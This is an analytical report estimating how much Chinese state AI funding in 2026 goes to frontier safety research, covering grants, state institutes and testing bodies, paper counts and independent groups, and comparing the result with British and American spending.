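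Guides like these can miss safety research that scientists propose themselves. Chinese groups published 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, according to a Concordia AI count cited by EconoTimes, so this research has funding, and general NSFC grants and university salaries are likely sources. The omission of this research from the guides shows only that the state did not request it by name.

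The NSFC also limits who can apply for its grants. Its AI programme requires a senior professional title and excludes postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and anyone without a registered host institution. The Major Program is slightly more open, since a doctorate is enough to lead a project. The AI programme's rules disadvantage a young field and exclude independent researchers. Nick Corvino, in an October 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, described independent safety research in China as having "basically no money", EconoTimes reported.

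Concordia AI discussed AI safety funding again in its brief of 15 October 2026. Five days later, EconoTimes still found a lack of figures for money aimed at safety. Safety funding could still change, because the next NSFC guide will be the first written after Xi's July speech in Shanghai, in which he spoke of loss of control in AI. Applications to the Major Program closed the day before that speech. The NSFC published its guides for both years in January, so the next is due in early 2027 if it keeps to that schedule.

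### How earlier researchers measured AI research spending

The guides cover only a small part of what the state spends on AI research. Two American teams studied this spending for 2018, but only one tried to estimate the total. Their figures are too old to use, but their methods still matter.

Acharya and Arnold, writing for CSET, started from the Ministry of Finance's figures for all public research and worked out what share went to AI. For basic research, they used the NSFC as a sample. A keyword search of its grants found 1,268 related to AI, worth 3.1 percent of the money. The NSFC's own statistics gave 1.2 percent for AI, or 3.2 percent with automation. They settled on 1 to 3 percent and applied it to the national total:

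64.9 billion yuan × 1 to 3 percent = about 650 million to 2 billion yuan ($90–290 million)

For applied research and development, they read funding calls from the National Key R&D Programs, which pay for work on practical problems. Of 594 sub-projects, 22 met a strict test that required explicit mention of AI, intelligent systems or AI methods. A generous test that accepted "smart" systems and robotics found 85. After allowing for differences in funding, they chose a range of 3 to 10 percent:

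371.8 billion yuan × 3 to 10 percent = about 11 to 37 billion yuan ($1.6–5.4 billion)

They added a very rough estimate of 1.8 to 19 billion yuan for military research, based on science spending that the ministry had not attributed to any purpose. This brought the total to between 13.5 and 57.5 billion yuan ($2–8.4 billion). They warned readers to rely only on its order of magnitude, a few billion dollars, which was enough to rebut claims that China was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research.

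Two months later, Colvin and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) published a figure of $138 million. To make a fair comparison with American government spending, they counted only civilian projects they could identify and treated the result as a minimum. They did not estimate a national total, and concluded that the available data could not support a credible one. Their comparison with CSET's data shows how far the two teams differed on the same programmes.

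| Funding programme, 2018 | Colvin and colleagues | Acharya and Arnold |
|---|---|---|
| NSFC | $32 million (1% of money examined) | $18–54 million (1.1–3.2%) |
| National Key R&D Programs | $24 million (0.7%) | $62–267 million (3–13%) |
| Megaprojects, the family that includes the Major Program | $82 million | $131 million |
| Total | $138 million | $211–452 million |

For these programmes, CSET's count is 1.5 to 3.3 times IDA's, mainly because the two define AI differently. IDA used the American government's system, which counts a project as AI only if it doesn't belong mainly to one of ten neighbouring fields, such as robotics or large-scale data analysis. In the American budget for 2020, this system counted $654 million as AI and placed another $319 million of AI-focused research in other fields.

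But definitions explain only a small part of the gap between the two figures. CSET's total is roughly 15 to 60 times IDA's minimum, mostly because CSET applied its percentages to all public research and added military spending. Colvin and colleagues objected to this kind of extrapolation. The NSFC and the key programmes account for only about a tenth of civilian public research spending, and both teams had picked programmes already known to support AI, so the percentages could be quite different for the other nine-tenths.

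CSET's approach can still give a rough figure for a single funder. At the same 1 to 3 percent share, AI research would receive about 420 million to 1.26 billion yuan ($61–182 million) from the NSFC's science fund in 2026. The true share is probably higher, since the field has grown a lot since 2018. Even the lower figure is 14 times the maximum that the NSFC's AI programme plans to award under its 2026 guide.

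The same method would work for safety. A researcher could search NSFC grant titles and abstracts with a narrow list of terms, such as "loss of control", and a broad one that includes *anquan*, then read the results to remove projects on geometric grids and cybersecurity. IDA's objection would apply even more strongly to extrapolating from the results. For example, multiplying all Chinese AI research funding by the Major Program's 7 percent would produce a national safety budget of hundreds of millions of yuan or more from three projects on hallucinations, with no evidence that the money exists.

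## The money and staff of China's AI safety bodies

Besides awarding grants, the Chinese state supports institutions that work on AI safety. The national AI safety network had no staff or budget of its own in October 2025. Other state bodies, such as Shanghai AI Lab and the testing institute CAICT, do safety work alongside other work, so even their total budgets would not show how much they spend on safety. Researchers outside these institutions have few sources of funding, and Chinese law restricts funding from abroad.

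### CnAISDA

The national network, CnAISDA, launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. Five of its eight founders are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, according to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). The other three are the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), which belongs to the industry ministry.

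CnAISDA's main task is to represent China in talks with AI safety institutes abroad, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* reported when the institute launched. The British and American institutes also test models made by companies in their own countries. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found few signs that CnAISDA would do the same.

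Many observers had expected a testing body. In July 2024, the Communist Party's leadership called for an "AI safety supervision system", and groups in Beijing and Shanghai then appeared to compete to become China's safety institute. According to Singer and colleagues, combining existing institutions in a network meant the government didn't have to choose one group. The network was probably also cheap, since its members already had researchers, offices and computers.

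*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, October 2025) reported that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. An official from China's planning agency had publicly confirmed that the government backed the network, but this political backing doesn't necessarily include funding.

It is unclear whether this was still true in late 2026. In July 2026 the Tsinghua institute described CnAISDA as a "collaborative network" and did not mention any staff or budget. CnAISDA and four other organisations had just hosted a workshop in Shanghai for more than 70 people. The main speakers came from member institutions. Andrew Yao presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated testing of frontier models, and Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Lab presented a scale for rating how well developed an organisation's safety measures are. This is consistent with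 a network that relies on its members' staff, but CnAISDA could have acquired a small office since 2025 without announcing it.

Tsinghua is at the centre of the network. CnAISDA has a university address and phone number, and several of its best-known figures are at Tsinghua, including Yao, the governance scholar Xue Lan and the former diplomat Fu Ying. If Tsinghua pays for the office and for their time, that money is already part of the university's spending, and a separate entry for CnAISDA would count it twice.

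Adding up the budgets of all eight founders would be a much larger error. Peking University teaches every subject. CCID coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and does work for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that CCID may be included to represent the interests of AI development and balance the members who care most about safety.

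The network's name also includes both aims, with "safety" first in English and "development" first in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think the difference may reflect an effort to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development as the main focus at home.

CnAISDA presented a document in Paris that encouraged countries to invest more in research on AI safety technology and proposed early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could threaten human survival. The Global AI Governance Action Plan made a similar request for investment five months later. Neither document named a sum. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, CnAISDA hosted panels on topics including the risks of AI agents and technical ways to verify international agreements.

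CnAISDA may lose even its diplomatic role. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China has proposed to base in Shanghai, would replace CnAISDA as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. In July 2026, CnAISDA still planned to represent China and advance research on frontier safety testing.

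The low estimate of state safety funding should therefore include nothing for CnAISDA. The high estimate could include some money for events and coordination, but only under the wide definition, because conferences are not research.

### Shanghai AI Lab

Shanghai AI Lab has done some of the clearest frontier safety research of any Chinese state institution. In July 2025 the lab and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets out a process for monitoring and managing risks from the most advanced systems. They also published an analysis that applies the framework to Chinese and foreign models.

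The tests covered risks that Chinese evaluators had rarely studied, including strategic deception and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The lab used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, which saved it the cost of writing its own. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, noted that the lab's choice of risks and methods had moved closer to British and American practice. Elmgren and colleagues call the work a significant step forward but consider the field far less mature in China than in Britain or the United States.

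The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, is one of the leaders listed on CnAISDA's website and has chaired a national working group on AI safety standards since March 2026. According to Concordia AI, he called at the group's first meeting for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising one another's test results. CAICT, by contrast, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in 2025. Zhou's view could affect spending because he runs a laboratory, but his remarks aren't evidence of how he divides its money.

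The lab's total budget wouldn't reveal it either, mainly because the lab also trains large models. Safety researchers and model developers can share computers, engineers and data, and some work serves both purposes. Suppose a laboratory spends 1 billion yuan a year, with 400 million for staff and 600 million for computing. If 5 percent of its staff costs and 1 percent of its computing go to safety tests, the cost is:

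20 million + 6 million = 26 million yuan

Now suppose another 5 percent of staff costs and 10 percent of the computing go to training the laboratory's own models to refuse dangerous requests. That costs 80 million yuan:

20 million + 60 million = 80 million yuan

This training makes the models both safer and easier to sell. In this invented example, counting it as safety spending raises the total from 26 million to 106 million yuan, or from 2.6 to 10.6 percent of the budget, so estimates based on the same budget can differ by a factor of about four. A list of staff by team and a log of computing jobs would narrow the range.

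Concordia AI estimates that the lab co-authored about one in ten Chinese papers on frontier safety. Safety could make up much more or less than a tenth of the lab's own research, so the estimate can't replace such records.

Partnerships also make the accounts harder to interpret. Concordia AI worked on the framework and the tests, so the lab's spending covers only part of their cost. Anyone who estimated the project's full cost from its results would have to subtract anything Concordia AI contributed from non-state sources to find the state's share.

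### State testing and standards bodies

CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, runs one of China's most prominent state-backed programmes for testing AI safety. After a year of publishing narrower results, it released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 in February 2026. The benchmark keeps three parts from the 2024 original, which cover harmful content, resistance to attack and safety in applications. Three new parts cover AI agents, safety in settings such as energy and finance, and frontier safety, which includes deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse.

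CAICT has announced frontier tests faster than it has run them. Its first results for 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Concordia AI found that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new benchmark's risks, and that it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest.

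In a year when CAICT runs no frontier tests, only its spending on designing them counts as frontier safety spending. Dividing the benchmark's cost evenly among its six parts would assign a sixth of it to frontier safety regardless of what CAICT spent there.

Companies can register for the tests. CAICT planned to test their models in June and July, then issue certificates and publish results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT has usually published results without naming the models, so the public can't see which companies did badly. If companies pay to take part, only the part of the cost that CAICT or the ministry covers is state funding.

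The separate ministry-led benchmark of July 2026 covers hallucinations and data leaks. It and CAICT's tests show that the state funds safety testing, mostly for problems that products already have.

The standards committee TC260 writes technical rules. Geopolitechs describes it as a way for the Cyberspace Administration of China to keep its influence over AI without issuing new binding laws. On 20 March 2026 the committee set up an AI safety working group, WG9. Until then, a group that also dealt with quantum computing had handled most of this work.

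WG9's leaders all hold posts at other institutions. The chair is Zhou Bowen, and one of the four vice-chairs, Wei Kai, is from CAICT. The other three vice-chairs come from police or information security bodies: the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. This mix reflects the word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". If the leaders' employers pay for their time, the group could do a lot of work with almost no budget.

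TC260's six priority areas for 2026 include agent safety, data protection, AI services that imitate people, and guardrails (controls that stop a system from doing harm). None of the six is specifically about loss of control, although standards for agents could cover part of it. TC260 also published a 90-page report on agent safety that describes 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter.

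Some of the committee's work is political. In its *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), the advocacy group Human Rights in China cites research by two other organisations, which found that China increasingly builds political requirements into its technical standards for generative AI. Work on those requirements counts as safety only under the wide definition.

Expertise is split among these bodies, so no single institution's budget can represent China's whole safety effort. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government in the talks between China and the United States has yet combined the ability to test models with national security authority, knowledge of industrial policy and diplomatic coordination.

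### The Beijing institutes

The city of Beijing has its own safety institute, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). Its director is Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has warned the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Singer and colleagues write that the institute works like a safety institute for the city and appears to test Chinese models. In 2026 it produced the security audit tool for the agent OpenClaw.

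Zeng was an early promoter of a national body. He announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and three months later he showed a slide at the United Nations with a name close to the one CnAISDA took. He is also a professor at the Academy's Institute of Automation, which helped found CnAISDA, so adding up the staff of CnAISDA, the Academy and Beijing-AISI could count him three times.

BAAI is a government-backed research centre and a hub for AI development in Beijing. In May 2026 it released FlagSafe, a platform for model safety, with three universities in Beijing, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and several other partners, according to Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026). The platform brings together projects on attacking models to find their weaknesses, defending them, and studying how they work internally.

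BAAI described FlagSafe as a collection of research projects, so some of the work probably predates the platform. NSFC grants or university salaries may have paid for it. If so, adding the grants to the full cost of FlagSafe would count the same research twice.

The table sorts the main products of the state-backed bodies by content, using the three definitions of safety research.

| Body | Product | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
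|---|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Conferences and proposals | No | No | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Framework and tests for frontier risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CAICT | Planned tests for deception and loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CAICT | Tests of agents on users' devices | No | Yes | Yes |
| TC260 | Standards for agents and guardrails | No | Borderline | Yes |
| Beijing-AISI | Security audit tool for OpenClaw | No | No | Yes |
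| BAAI and partners | FlagSafe platform | Borderline | Yes | Yes |

Shanghai AI Lab's entry is the only one in the table that clearly meets the narrow definition and describes finished work. The low estimate for frontier safety spending at these institutions therefore depends heavily on that lab. FlagSafe is borderline because its attack and defence projects could deal with either dangerous weapons advice or ordinary misuse.

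### What the paper counts measure

Most of the key groups in Chinese frontier safety research are at universities, which spread their spending on it over many departments. Concordia AI has counted papers instead, and its monthly count rose from about 36 in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes.

The field has also grown a lot over a longer period. In its spring 2024 report, Concordia AI counted nearly 15 papers a month and 11 key groups.

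| Period | Papers per month | Key groups |
|---|---|---|
| Six months to spring 2024 | Nearly 15 | 11 |
| June 2025 | About 36 | Not given |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

The first row is a six-month average, while the others are single months. A conference deadline can raise the number of papers in one month and lower it in the next, so the rise from 36 to 57 may partly be chance. The rise from 15 to 57 is too large to explain that way, unless Concordia AI also changed what it counts.

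The selection of papers could affect the numbers as much as timing does. EconoTimes reports the 2026 count without explaining how Concordia AI chose the papers. The 2024 report gives some idea of the scope, since its examples of frontier work include making models forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for power-seeking. Those subjects fit the narrow definition, but a count that also included general work on robustness or interpretability would be closer to the middle definition. Before using the counts to estimate spending, a researcher would need to check a sample of the papers against the definition.

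Even a perfect count would be a poor guide to money. A paper by two doctoral students who test a small model costs far less than one that compares dozens of large models on dangerous tasks. If the average cost in April 2026 was 50,000 yuan, the total was:

57 × 50,000 = 2.85 million yuan ($410,000)

At an average of 1 million yuan, the total would be 57 million yuan ($8.3 million), 20 times the lower estimate. Neither average comes from data, and we can't tell from the number of papers which is more accurate.

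The count also doesn't show who paid. Tsinghua University and Ant Group, a private company, worked together on a security framework for OpenClaw. Researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University jointly disclosed and fixed a flaw in the same software. Treating both projects as entirely state-funded would count Ant's money as the state's, while crediting each project in full to every institution involved would count the second one three times.

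The number of papers can also grow without more funding. Professors may move from other subjects to safety because it has become more prominent, and AI tools can help the same number of researchers write faster. The growth in papers since 2024 is good evidence that more Chinese researchers are publishing on frontier safety, but not that state funding has grown at the same rate.

University groups have an important advantage over independent ones because their members already have salaries, students and a place to work. A professor can begin a safety project before winning a grant for it. At public universities, this support is hidden state funding.

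### Independent groups and foreign money

Nick Corvino wrote in a ChinaTalk essay that independent safety research has "basically no money". According to EconoTimes, he argued that limited philanthropy and a lack of established full-time jobs leave researchers few ways to make a career. His description of the funding is a judgement, because there are no figures for how much independent groups receive.

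Tsinghua's Institute for Philanthropy and the firm Yishan Data estimated that China's social organisations and Red Cross bodies received donations worth 151 billion yuan ($21 billion) in 2023, including goods. Companies gave about 77 percent of this and individuals about 22 percent. Scientific research received 14.6 billion yuan ($2.1 billion), but the data doesn't show how much of that, if any, went to AI safety.

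One-thousandth of the donations for scientific research would be 14.6 million yuan ($2.1 million), nearly five times what the NSFC planned to spend on its whole generative AI call of December 2023. The shortage that Corvino describes therefore results partly from what donors choose to support and what the rules allow them to support.

Corvino traces the growth of China's modern charitable sector to the years after the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, and treats the 2016 Charity Law as a milestone in its regulation. A 2023 amendment added that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. He argues that the rules and funding structure favour work inside established institutions.

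The Overseas NGO Law places further restrictions on foreign nonprofits. They may not carry out or finance activities in China unless they register an office there or file a project as a temporary activity through a Chinese partner. If an American foundation used a partner to pay a researcher in Shanghai to study deception in AI agents, for example, the money would have to go through the partner's bank account and be accounted for separately.

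The law makes small grants to individuals difficult, though it doesn't ban foreign money for safety research. Registering an office to fund one researcher would make little sense, so a foreign foundation would need a Chinese partner. The easiest partner to find may be an established institution, which would again leave the independent researcher dependent on the kind of institution they work outside.

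American rules can also discourage cooperation. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The listing doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, but Elmgren and colleagues expect it to deter such contact because the limits are unclear for a technical subject such as AI.

These restrictions make state funding more important. Foundations can't easily pay for independent research in China, so a small state budget for safety leaves a larger gap than it would in a country where they could. The main alternatives to state money are companies and customers.

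Customers pay for some kinds of safety work. A company that wants to launch a public AI product in China must get onto a government list, which had more than 6,000 approved companies by March 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. Vendors sell help with the application, and more formal safety firms offer other services to AI companies. Most of this work helps companies meet existing rules. It gives specialists in *anquan* an income, but a company that needs approval soon has less reason to pay for research on whether future systems might escape control.

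Concordia AI, a group outside the state, has grown despite these limits. In spring 2026 it announced seven new team members for research, events and safety testing. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026 and briefed technical staff. The group's growth is weak evidence about the prospects of individual researchers, who lack its reputation and its contacts with state institutions. A count of state funding should include only the part of its budget, if any, that comes from the state.

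Concordia AI also runs a public monitor of frontier AI risks, which tests 47 models for dangers involving cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

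## Calculating the share that goes to safety

Frontier AI safety research gets roughly 0.7 percent of the Chinese state's traceable AI funding in 2026. This is the middle of three estimates, which range from 0.04 to 6.7 percent because nearly all the safety figures and many of the capability figures rest on assumptions. The share is safety funding divided by the sum of safety and capability funding, and both amounts should cover the same year and the same channels.

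### A first calculation

The simplest version compares one set of researchers with one fund. It uses 2026 as the year and the narrow definition of safety research. The budgets of China's key safety research groups are unknown, so the cost has to come from staff numbers. Only the first of these inputs comes from a source:

- There are 28 groups, by Concordia AI's count.
- Each has 15 full-time researchers (assumption).
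- Each researcher costs 500,000 yuan ($72,000) a year, including overheads and equipment (assumption).
- The state pays the whole cost (assumption).

28 × 15 × 500,000 = 210 million yuan ($30 million)

On the capability side, the national AI fund has 60 billion yuan. If it invests all of that in five years (assumption), it spends 12 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) a year:

210 million ÷ (210 million + 12 billion) = 1.7 percent

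The share is larger if only the fund's grant equivalent counts. That is 3 billion yuan ($410 million) a year if the fund is fully invested and the state gives up five percentage points of return (both assumptions):

210 million ÷ (210 million + 3 billion) = 6.5 percent

The research is identical in both calculations. Counting the fund differently nearly quadrupled the share.

The method gives a misleading result when applied only to the fund's known payments. These come to 5.4 billion yuan, which implies a yearly subsidy of 270 million and raises the safety share to 44 percent. This does not mean that almost half of the state's support for AI goes to safety, because the calculation compares 210 million for a whole field of research with 270 million for the known purchases of one fund. The fund also pays no university salaries, so the calculation includes the pay of safety researchers but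 not the pay of academics who make AI more capable. A better estimate would need to include more channels of capability funding and use firmer numbers for staff.

### How many researchers, at what cost

Fifteen full-time researchers per group is probably a high estimate. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. The two run a Chinese AI safety community and are looking for donors, so they have a reason to stress the shortage. But even ByteDance, one of the country's largest technology firms, began recruiting only 10 researchers for its research unit's new Alignment and Preparedness team, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). A university group can reach 15 by counting doctoral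 students, though few of its professors would work on safety full time.

The number of papers gives a rough check on the number of researchers. Chinese groups published 57 papers on frontier safety in April 2026, or 684 a year at that rate. If 420 researchers wrote them all, they averaged 1.6 papers each a year. The average rises to nearly three with 240 researchers and almost seven with 100, which is hard to believe even in a field that publishes quickly. However, some of the papers come from outside the key groups. In 2024, Concordia AI credited its key groups with a "substantial portion" of the papers.

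The cost per researcher is even less certain. In their 2025 guide to basic research on large models, Shanghai's science commission and Shanghai AI Lab offered 500,000 yuan ($68,000) for an entire one-year project. A group with 15 researchers would need 15 such grants a year to reach the cost assumed above. If that assumption is right, university salaries must cover much of the difference. But work that trains or tests large models could need as much money for computing as for people.

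Not all 28 groups belong to the state, either. Twenty are at universities, and the other eight could be companies or state laboratories. The low estimate leaves those eight out, the middle one assumes that half are state-funded, and the high one includes them all.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-funded groups | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| Full-time researchers per group (assumption) | 5 | 10 | 15 |
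| Yearly cost per researcher (assumption) | 300,000 yuan | 500,000 yuan | 1 million yuan |
| Cost of staff and equipment | 30 million yuan | 120 million yuan | 420 million yuan |
| Subsidised computing for safety (assumption) | 0 | 0 | 35 million yuan |
| Total | 30 million yuan ($4 million) | 120 million yuan ($17 million) | 455 million yuan ($66 million) |

The 35 million yuan is 5 percent of the known compute vouchers. The table has no row for research grants because the cost per researcher already includes whatever those grants pay for.

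### Capability money in 2026

The next table shows yearly capability funding in billions of yuan. The middle column spreads the national AI fund over its 13-year life, and the highest column shows the yearly amount if the fund invests everything in five years.

| Channel | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI fund | 3.1 (known payments) | 4.6 (even pace over 13 years) | 12 (five years) |
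| Big Fund III, chips for AI | 2.2 (a tenth, over 13 years) | 6.6 (30 percent, over 13 years) | 28.4 (half, over five years) |
| NSFC grants for AI | 0.4 (1 percent of its fund) | 1.3 (3 percent) | 4.2 (10 percent) |
| Compute vouchers and similar subsidies | 0.7 | 1.1 | 5.6 (with Shenzhen's subsidies) |
| Beijing's AI and robotics fund | 0 | 3.3 (half for AI) | 6.7 (all for AI) |
| State investors in DeepSeek's second round | 0 | 0 | 28.5 |
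| Total | 6.4 ($0.9 billion) | 16.9 ($2.4 billion) | 85.4 ($12.4 billion) |

Every percentage and period in the table is an assumption except the AI fund's 13-year period. The Shenzhen figure also assumes the city repeated its 2025 subsidies in 2026.

Two rows leave out some money to avoid double counting. Big Fund III's row starts from 284 billion yuan because the other 60 billion is already counted under the AI fund. The DeepSeek row excludes the company's first funding round, in which the AI fund bought a stake.

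Even the highest column omits bank loans, government purchases, the state venture fund and most local funds. The largest omission may be applied research. Acharya and Arnold put public spending on applied AI research and development at 11 to 37 billion yuan in 2018. Adding that dated estimate to the middle column would cut the middle safety share from 0.7 percent to between 0.2 and 0.4 percent.

### Three cases

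The low case combines the smallest estimate of safety money with the largest estimate of capability money, and the high case does the reverse. In billions of yuan:

Low: 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 85.4) = 0.04 percent

Middle: 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 16.9) = 0.7 percent

High: 0.455 ÷ (0.42 + 6.4) = 6.7 percent

The high case adds only 0.42 billion below the line because the computing for safety is already part of the 6.4 billion.

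Both extremes are unlikely because each requires every assumption to err in the same direction. The low case also requires 100 people to have written most of the field's papers. The high case excludes nine-tenths of Big Fund III's remaining money as irrelevant to AI, even though AI drives much of the demand for advanced chips. A share between 0.2 and 2 percent seems more likely, but that range is a judgement rather than a calculated result.

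The next table starts from the middle case and changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Range tried | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per researcher | 300,000 to 1 million yuan | 0.4–1.4% |
| Researchers per group | 5 to 15 | 0.4–1.1% |
| State-funded groups | 20 to 28 | 0.6–0.8% |
| National AI fund's yearly spending | 12 billion to 3.1 billion yuan | 0.5–0.8% |
| Big Fund III's yearly spending on AI chips | 28.4 billion to 2.2 billion yuan | 0.3–1.0% |
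| State investors in DeepSeek | Included | 0.3% |
| State investment funds | Subsidy only | 1.3% |

The share depends most on the cost per researcher, followed closely by Big Fund III's chip spending. Better data on staff would therefore help about as much as better data on chips and be much easier to collect. A survey of 28 groups could establish the number of researchers, while only the fund knows which of its chip companies serve AI.

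The last row counts grants and vouchers in full, but counts only about 45 percent of the money in the investment funds as subsidy, which is the cumulative effect of losing five percentage points of return a year for 13 years. The share that goes to safety nearly doubles, a much smaller increase than in the first calculation, because the total also includes money from the other channels.

Changing the definition of safety could affect the share more than anything in the table. If the middle definition covers five times as many researchers as the narrow one, an assumption not based on any count, the middle share rises to 3.4 percent. The wide definition would also include content control and cybersecurity, whose budgets are unknown and could exceed all other safety spending.

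### The share within research grants

Andrew Yao and Xue Lan endorsed a target of spending a third of AI research and development funding on safety. The 0.7 percent figure can't be used to check whether China meets that target, because it is calculated from funding that also includes chips and company shares. Research grants are the closest match to the funding the target covers.

The NSFC's AI programme planned 48 to 60 million yuan of awards in its 2025 guide, of which 0 to 20.4 million could count as safety under the middle definition. Another state grant call offered 35 million yuan ($4.8 million) for 10 to 15 two-year projects starting in January 2025. Its section on AI governance and safety had three directions: testing the risks of AI agents, making models controllable from within, and aligning them with human values. All three mix safety with other aims, such as protecting the copyright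 of models and detecting AI-generated content.

If the call funded one project in each direction (assumption), at 2 to 3 million yuan each, safety received 6 to 9 million. The two calls together come to 83 to 95 million yuan ($11–13 million). In millions of yuan, the share under the middle definition is:

Lowest: 6 ÷ 95 = 6 percent

Highest: (20.4 + 9) ÷ 95 = 31 percent

The highest figure is close to the one-third share that Yao and Xue asked for. But it comes from counting every borderline project entirely as safety, including one to train a new language model. Under the narrow definition, only the project on human values might qualify, so the share is between zero and about 4 percent.

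The 2026 guides give similar results under the middle definition. Safety gets at most a third of the money in the NSFC's guide and about 7 percent of the projects in the Major Program's. The Major Program's guide sets the same minimum for matching money in all six tasks. If every project brings in only that minimum, matching money raises safety and capability funding by the same proportion, so safety's share doesn't change.

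One direction in the 2025 Shanghai guide funds up to two projects, at 500,000 yuan each, on models that evolve on their own through continual learning and feedback from their surroundings. Such models are close to the self-training AI that Zheng Nanning warned about, but a project to build them counts as capability, even if its results might help people who study the danger.

Together, these calls cover a small part of China's AI grants. If AI receives 3 percent of the NSFC's science fund, or 1.26 billion yuan, a third of that is 420 million yuan ($61 million) a year. At 500,000 yuan each, that would support 840 researchers, twice as many as in the first calculation. Safety projects that scientists proposed themselves may already receive some of this money.

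### Britain

Britain's government publishes more about its safety grants than China's does. The AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), tests leading models before release, advises the government and funds outside research. Its largest known grant scheme is the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend.

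The institute says it received more than 800 applications for the first round, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with £27 million ($36 million, assuming $1.35 to the pound) available. The average is £450,000 ($610,000) a project, and according to the Alignment Project's page, the maximum is £1 million. The NSFC's alignment project of December 2023 had 500,000 yuan, about an eighth of the British average. Lower pay in China explains part of the gap.

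OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million, and Microsoft and others contributed too, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Philanthropists and Canada's AI safety institute also back the fund. The British state's part is therefore at most £21.4 million ($29 million).

For the rest of Britain's AI research, the best figure comes from UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder. UKRI has committed £1.6 billion ($2.2 billion) directly to AI for 2026 to 2030, or £400 million ($540 million) a year at an even pace. If the Alignment Project spends its £21.4 million over two years (assumption), the share is:

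10.7 million ÷ (10.7 million + 400 million) = 2.6 percent

A low estimate is 1.2 percent, counting only the £15 million that the institute gives as the minimum for its own grant funding, spread over three years. A high estimate is 6.2 percent, counting all £21.4 million in a single year plus the £5 million Challenge Fund, which the UK government launched in March 2025 for research on AI misuse and the protection of critical systems.

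The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* explains that UKRI's total includes work it will carry out for DSIT. Because DSIT is the institute's parent department, some safety money could appear on both sides of the calculation. UKRI's strategy also covers explainable AI and systems that keep a person involved in decisions, some of which would count as safety under the middle definition. The total also omits AI spending spread through the rest of UKRI's budget.

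These shares leave out what the institute spends on its own staff and tests, which may well be more than it gives away. Each £10 million a year of in-house work adds about 2.3 percentage points to the 2.6 percent. Assuming the institute spends £50 million a year in-house, the share is 13 percent. A fair comparison with China would then have to include spending on in-house safety work at Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT, and neither figure is known.

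### The United States

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its budget for the 2026 fiscal year at $11.0 million. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter from members of Congress, gives a figure of $10 million, out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement.

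CAISI therefore receives about a fifth of NIST's AI money, but NIST is a small part of federal AI research. A current federal total on the same basis is hard to find. The American budget for 2020 had $973 million for AI research, counting AI-focused work in neighbouring fields. Using that as a stand-in:

11 million ÷ (11 million + 973 million) = 1.1 percent

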